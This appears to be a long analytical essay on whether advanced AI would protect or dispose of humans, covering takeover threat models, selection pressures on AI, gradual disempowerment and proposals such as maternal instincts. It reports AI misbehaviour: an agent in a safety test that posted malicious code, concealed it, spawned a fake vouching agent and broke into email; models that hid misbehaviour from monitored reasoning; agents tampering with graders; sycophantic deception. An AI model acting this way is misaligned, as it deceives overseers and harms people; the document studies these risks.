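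AIs might also be able to get humans' land without breaking any property rule. They could impose a high land tax on everyone. An AI that filled its land with computers could pay the tax, while a family that used its land for a house and a vegetable garden might have to sell. Every owner would have the same legal rights, and an AI would have reason to fear losing its own land only if that land was unproductive.

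### Who lost their property in the past

Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took grain from peasants. Assadi says in the interview that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The world war and the civil war must have caused some of this decline, but the Bolsheviks gave up these policies within a few years. They had threatened nearly everyone's property, including that of the people whose work they depended on.

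The United States took land from the Cherokees, a group it could easily single out. They had made treaties with the federal government, and many had taken up the kind of farming it encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's administration still had them removed to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. But taking the Cherokees' property did not destroy white Americans' confidence in their own, and they went on buying land and investing in it.

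British rule in India was less drastic. The British did not confiscate all property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, by contrast, colonists killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and sent the remaining few to a penal settlement, where most died.

Assadi thinks the worst cases happen when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one and the two share no law. He expects AIs that develop gradually within human institutions to behave more like Amazon, which doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. The Cherokees are a difficult case for this view, because they had treaties and had adopted many of the settlers' ways.

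Thompson's model suggests another explanation. The British in India lived largely off taxes on farmers they couldn't have replaced, whereas settlers in America and Tasmania wanted the land for themselves. In the model's terms, *G* was low in India and high in the other two places. These few cases differ in too many ways to settle which explanation is right, but an AI that didn't need human workers would be more like the settlers.

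### Would slight concern be enough?

An AI with no use for humans might still spare them if it cared about them even slightly. Let *k* be the share of its resources it would give up by leaving them alive, and *v* the value it places on their survival, as a share of the value of everything it could own. It spares them if *v* > *k*.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's post that *k* would be tiny. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by about a month, which would hardly matter given how much there is to collect. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on nature reserves and on gods that many people doubt exist.

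Soares gives several reasons why even an AI indifferent to people would kill them. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could burn. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. And humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them could be simpler than watching them forever. Another commenter answers that guarding humans closely would take few resources compared with feeding them, so an AI that cared about them slightly could disarm them and let them live.

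Yudkowsky objects that a low *k* doesn't help if *v* is zero. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, and his money would run out after about two billion such gifts. An AI that did want humans to live could keep them alive with far less than all of Earth's sunlight, since eight billion people's bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of what reaches the planet.

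The disagreement is mainly about *v*. Christiano thinks minds tend to pick up many messy preferences, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He sees no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully.

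An AI that cared slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to giving free people what they want. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to die. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They also expect an AI's preferences to affect one another. Just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them in ways they would hate.

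The problem of replaceable partners also arises here, because even if the AI likes having something human-like around, existing humans have to compete with whatever else it could make from the same resources. The value *v* can protect them only if it measures how much the AI prefers them to the best substitute. Christiano's argument that sparing humans would take few resources doesn't help here, because the substitute might take no more than they do.

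It is hard to be sure that an AI's slight concern for humans would turn out badly for them. People's concern for animals is patchy and often selfish, yet it keeps some horses alive after they stop being useful. Soares doesn't rule out that humans might survive on a small reserve or in an alien zoo, and says he hasn't thought much about which is likelier. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

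He worries more about war between AIs than about indifference, which he doesn't think is the most likely cause of those deaths. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing if it waits a month to keep Earth habitable. If a rival could use that month to seize half of what they are fighting over, *k* rises from perhaps a trillionth to a half. An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of everything would spare humans in peacetime but not in such a war. Soares expects one AI to win quickly, which would make any such war short, but humans would still have to survive it before the winner could spare them at little loss to itself.

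## What selects AI systems, and whether it rewards care for humans

If an AI has no use for humans, its treatment of them depends on how much it values their survival, and that depends on which AI systems people build, keep and copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names gradient descent as the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. This training procedure adjusts a model's internal settings in small steps to improve its score on some objective. Developers then choose which versions to release, buyers choose which to use, and regulators can keep a system off the market. The systems that do well become more common, and developers base new ones on them.

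For now, humans have unusually strong partner choice over AI. Someone who is turned down as a business partner can look for another, but a model that its developer shuts down normally has no alternative partner.

### Scoring well and helping

People can reward an AI only for what they notice. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of the danger is that training gives AI systems a reason to get high scores, which is different from helping people. Christiano is known for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes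 highly rated answers more likely. He and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now regard it as a temporary fix.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and fails at ten. If it admits every failure, it scores 90. If it hides them and graders catch seven, it scores 93, so training favours hiding. If graders also deduct a point for each hidden failure they catch, hiding scores only 86, and training favours honesty. But if the tasks get harder to check and graders catch only four, hiding scores 92 and training favours it again, even if the graders are as strict as before and want honesty just as much.

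Christiano's example came from a safety test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. A customer who saw only the finished task might have been pleased.

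In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that animals evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful. It predicts that this will produce submissive, even sycophantic systems. That would make takeover somewhat less worrying, but a system can try to please its users without caring for them. For example, a sycophantic medical adviser might tell Ben that his leg is healing well, even if it isn't, because he gives higher ratings when he hears good news.

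Not everyone affected by an AI gets to choose it. An insurer looking for a system to handle claims may pick the one that pays out least, and the sick people making the claims have no say. Partner choice favors AIs that treat their buyers well. It protects other people only if the buyers care about them or the law makes buyers take their interests into account.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects humans to lose much of this influence. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions, since users abandoned the slow ones and rivals imitated Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because companies build many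 different ones, reuse the designs that work and drop the rest.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend this. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law whenever nobody will find out. If that brings in more money, other companies will copy the second company's approach. Similarly, an AI that a business can't easily switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

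Competition also makes it hard for humans to stay in charge. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't. If AIs design their successors, many generations could pass while people are still examining the first. Hendrycks's conclusion requires only some developers to be careless, because their systems could outcompete the others.

He considers whether the usual explanations of cooperation would protect humans. Reciprocity protects them only while they have something to offer. He compares humanity's position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. He expects that AIs will have good reasons to cooperate with one another and that humans will be left out.

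Hendrycks covers reputation in the same few paragraphs, perhaps too quickly. Other AIs might refuse to deal with any AI that had robbed humans, but, as with property rights, a rule that protected only AIs would be just as stable. He does not argue in detail that AIs would choose the narrower rule, though nothing in his account favours the wider one.

In his view, kinship makes selection even less likely to favour AIs that help humans. Humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and AIs are far more similar to one another than to humans, so whatever took the place of kinship would lead them to favour their own kind. (The paper states Hamilton's condition the wrong way round, but the point doesn't depend on it.) Competition between groups wouldn't favour helping humans either, because a mixed group of humans and AIs would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something.

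Hendrycks also doubts that intelligence would make AIs kind. For that to happen, reasoning would have to lead them to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them. He has more hope for well-designed training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and coalitions that stop any one AI from exploiting the rest. He thinks each of these has weaknesses and recommends using several at once.

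### Domestic animals and feral ones

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering a string of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists would build a model. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too.

Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by letting dogs with those traits reproduce and keeping aggressive ones from doing so. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that the same is true of AI as long as people decide which systems to copy. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody is choosing, but a breeder's results depend on what the breeder wants. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild in that engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from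 rival systems, so lines of descent become tangled.

They don't claim that domestication makes AIs safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AIs to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power would be very dangerous. They call this going feral. A feral AI might still plan its own development, so even then selection wouldn't have to be blind.

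One worry is that a selfish AI would pretend to be tame until it escaped. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, since the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. Their reply is weaker if training can teach deception directly. The model in the grading example can learn to hide its failures because hiding them scores well, without caring about its own survival.

There is evidence that AI developers can mistakenly select for models that hide misbehaviour, whereas dog breeders can usually tell which puppies bite. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and continued it. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much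 of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The dispute is therefore now mainly about how well humans can judge AI systems and how long they will keep deciding which ones spread, rather than whether natural selection applies to AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will at first control which systems spread by allocating computing power, but that as AIs do more of the design work, their traits will also depend on how successfully earlier systems spread their descendants.

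### When selection favours helpful AI

Lo and Zhao provide the kind of model requested on Marginal Revolution. They consider lineages of AI systems that share the same design and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy can spend all its resources on copying itself, or spend a share *c* of them on a service to humans. Humans can reward the copy for this service with extra resources worth a share *B* of its normal income, but they sometimes reward the wrong systems.

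Let *d* be the chance that humans reward a helpful system minus the chance that they reward an unhelpful one. Selection favours lineages that always help if

*dB* ≥ *c*

If humans judge correctly 90% of the time, they reward nine in ten helpful systems and one in ten unhelpful ones, so *d* is 0.8. The table shows how large the reward must be when helping takes a tenth of a system's resources.

| How often humans judge correctly | Smallest reward, as a share of normal income |
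|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | no reward is enough |

In the last row, humans are guessing. AI systems might still depend on them completely, and might all do better if people were healthy and rich. But a lineage that made people healthier would share the benefit with rivals that had done nothing, so it would still fall behind. Depending on humans doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to help them.

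Smaller rewards can still favour some helping, because helping can work as insurance. Copies that share a design can all fail together, perhaps because of a bug or a power shortage, and humans may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. Suppose such a failure happens in one cycle out of 50, helping again takes a tenth of a system's resources, and humans offer no other reward. If humans always recognise helpful systems and no AI can restore itself, a lineage does best when a fifth of its copies help and the rest concentrate on spreading. A lineage with no helpers would grow faster in ordinary cycles but die out at the first failure.

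This protection is easy to lose. In the same example, selection favours no helping if humans judge correctly less than about 86% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, helping disappears once AI systems can provide themselves with about a fifth of the restoration that humans can give them. It can also disappear without any new technology, if the AI population keeps growing and humans have to divide a fixed amount of restoration among more copies.

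An AI lineage might also invest in repairing itself. If humans judge correctly 95% of the time and can restore one copy for each copy they choose to help, each unit of resources spent serving them brings in nine extra units of restoration after a failure. Once the same unit spent on self-repair brings in more than nine, selection starts to favour self-repair over serving humans. The change is abrupt, so a long period of helpful behaviour wouldn't show that the threshold was far away.

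Humans also face a free-rider problem. Checking which AIs deserve a reward takes effort, but everybody benefits from the better behaviour it produces, whether or not they check. In the model, checking eventually dies out if the people who do it get no private benefit. With some private benefit, it can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

Lo and Zhao also find that the amount of help that selection favours may be too small to prevent the human population from declining. Harsh penalties don't easily solve this, because they can make it more worthwhile to evade checks or only appear to comply. If humans enforce good behaviour for a while and then stop, the behaviour gradually erodes unless rewards still favour it.

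The model shows that selection can favour helping humans over ignoring them, which is more than Hendrycks's argument would suggest. But humans aren't weak in this model, because they can give an AI resources or let it disappear. A man like Ben, who can do neither, benefits only if other people reward AI systems for looking after him. The model also doesn't predict the future, because nobody has measured most of its quantities and companies don't restore failed systems out of gratitude.

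### When institutions no longer need people

Humans could also lose influence without any AI turning against them or seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits this idea, called gradual disempowerment, to a 2025 proposal by Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to serve people.

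Suppose a government spends 30 a year on schools, hospitals and police. Its citizens pay 50 a year in tax with these services and would pay 10 without them. A government that cared only about revenue would provide the services, because they cost 30 and bring in an extra 40. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and citizens pay 15 with the services and 5 without. The services now bring in only 10, so the same government would cut them, however much tax it collected from AI companies. Citizens might still vote it out or riot, but riots are less of a threat to a government with automated police.

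The best real-world comparison is with countries that live off oil or minerals. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argues that the governments of these countries often do less for ordinary people than those with more varied economies, and that AI could have the same effect everywhere. One commenter objects that its examples, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many other ways to prove anything. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969. Its experience suggests that a government can keep treating its citizens well after it stops depending on their work, but it doesn't show that oil money would have produced such treatment.

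In the short run, automation may leave governments with too little money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where countries tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises the value of economic output by 12% but shifts income from wages to capital. Automating more of the public sector then increases pressure on budgets in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem. Governments could respond by taxing capital more, but they would then depend on the owners of the machines and have more reason to please them.

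Critics think people could protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies, or that the state could tax AI and distribute the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that people may be able to deal with problems as they appear. Handing decisions to AI could even be good for people, it argues, if the AI shares their aims, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Others point out that European aristocrats lost much of their power in the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off.

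Supporters answer that a loyal AI for every person might not be enough. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one supporter imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. The commenter isn't sure which would happen, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier when everyone becomes smarter at once.

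The aristocrats are a mixed comparison. Many kept land and money that the new economy could use, and laws that the rising classes also wanted. Humans who own shares might be in the same position, but whether they could keep those shares depends on the arguments about property in the previous section. Votes, shares and taxes are ways for people to keep some leverage when they are no longer needed, but they would be much easier to set up while people are still needed.

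### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can also let AI agents interact and see which ones prosper. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a version of the donation game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, agents met in random pairs, and one decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation, and agents who gave in one round received in the next.

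After the game, the half of the agents with the most resources survived into the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. The researchers ran each generation's game twice so that every agent had one turn at receiving in the last round, when there were no future rounds to consider. Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those running on GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups gained from it. All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

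The experiment shows that a habit of giving can survive selection among AI agents, even when each is instructed to end up with as much as possible. But it doesn't test whether selection rewards helping agents that can't return help, because every agent in it takes turns giving and receiving.

The researchers could test this with a small change to the experiment. They could add an agent that only receives, tell the other agents why, and compare how often donors that give to it survive with how often other donors do. Each gift to this agent would lower the donor's ranking unless others gave the donor more in return. If donors with a record of such gifts attracted enough help to make up the loss, selection would favour kindness to the powerless in that setting. If they gave only because the model's developer had trained it to be generous, they would gradually disappear from the population.

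*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* comes closer to testing unequal power. Some of its dominant agents took much less than others, which suggests that training can produce restraint, but the experiment doesn't show which models would spread.

AI systems may also come to choose partners themselves, and they may not choose humans. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, academic papers and films from written descriptions. The models consistently tended to pick items described by a language model over items described by a human. They may be responding only to the style, and a human seller can have an AI write the advertisement. But the seller would then need an AI to compete, which is a small example of how people could lose the power of partner choice without anyone intending it.

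### Maternal instincts

Hinton has proposed making AI care about humans the way a mother cares about her baby: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he argued that trying to keep AI permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He said a baby and its mother were the only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

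A mother cares for her baby for years, even though it has almost no leverage over her, because it carries her genes. Evolution has often produced the opposite behaviour toward the young of others. Hendrycks notes that male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, causing an estimated quarter of cub deaths. An AI shares no genes with humans, so there is no reason to expect it to develop a maternal instinct toward them on its own.

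Training could perhaps take the place of kinship in selecting for care. Lo and Zhao point out that their condition, *dB* ≥ *c*, is Hamilton's rule with relatedness replaced by *d*, a measure of how reliably humans reward the systems that help them. If developers could always tell caring systems from uncaring ones and copied only the caring ones, selection would favour care as strongly as it does between close relatives.

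However, a mother stays related to her baby even when nobody is watching her, whereas an AI is rewarded for caring only as long as humans can recognise care and control which systems spread. Hinton's proposal is meant for a time when humans can do neither. Care would then have to continue after the selection that produced it had ended, as it does when a chimpanzee adopts an unrelated orphan.

The AI might also care about the wrong thing. Evolution gave birds an urge to feed whatever is begging in their nest, and cuckoos exploit it by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Developers might similarly produce an AI that responds to smiles, thanks or high ratings, and it might later find something that supplies these more easily than humans do.

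Too much devotion, even if real, could be bad for people. Hendrycks worries that very helpful AIs could leave humans feeble and dependent, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who are too weak to walk. Babies normally grow up and take charge of their own lives, but under Hinton's plan humans might never do so unless the AI also wanted them to be independent. A mother also doesn't let her baby decide everything, so "control" may be too strong a word for the baby's influence over her.

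The proposal's best feature is that an AI that cared about humans might preserve that care. A mother would probably refuse a pill that would stop her loving her child, and the AI would have a similar reason to build successors that also cared about humans. Boudry and Friederich's point that AIs may direct their own evolution would then count in humanity's favour. But rivals that devoted no resources to humans might outgrow the caring AI, as in the earlier example of two AIs competing for a galaxy.

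Nobody has yet shown how to give an AI such an instinct and be sure it will last. In November 2026, Hinton told the audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. This time he compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult.
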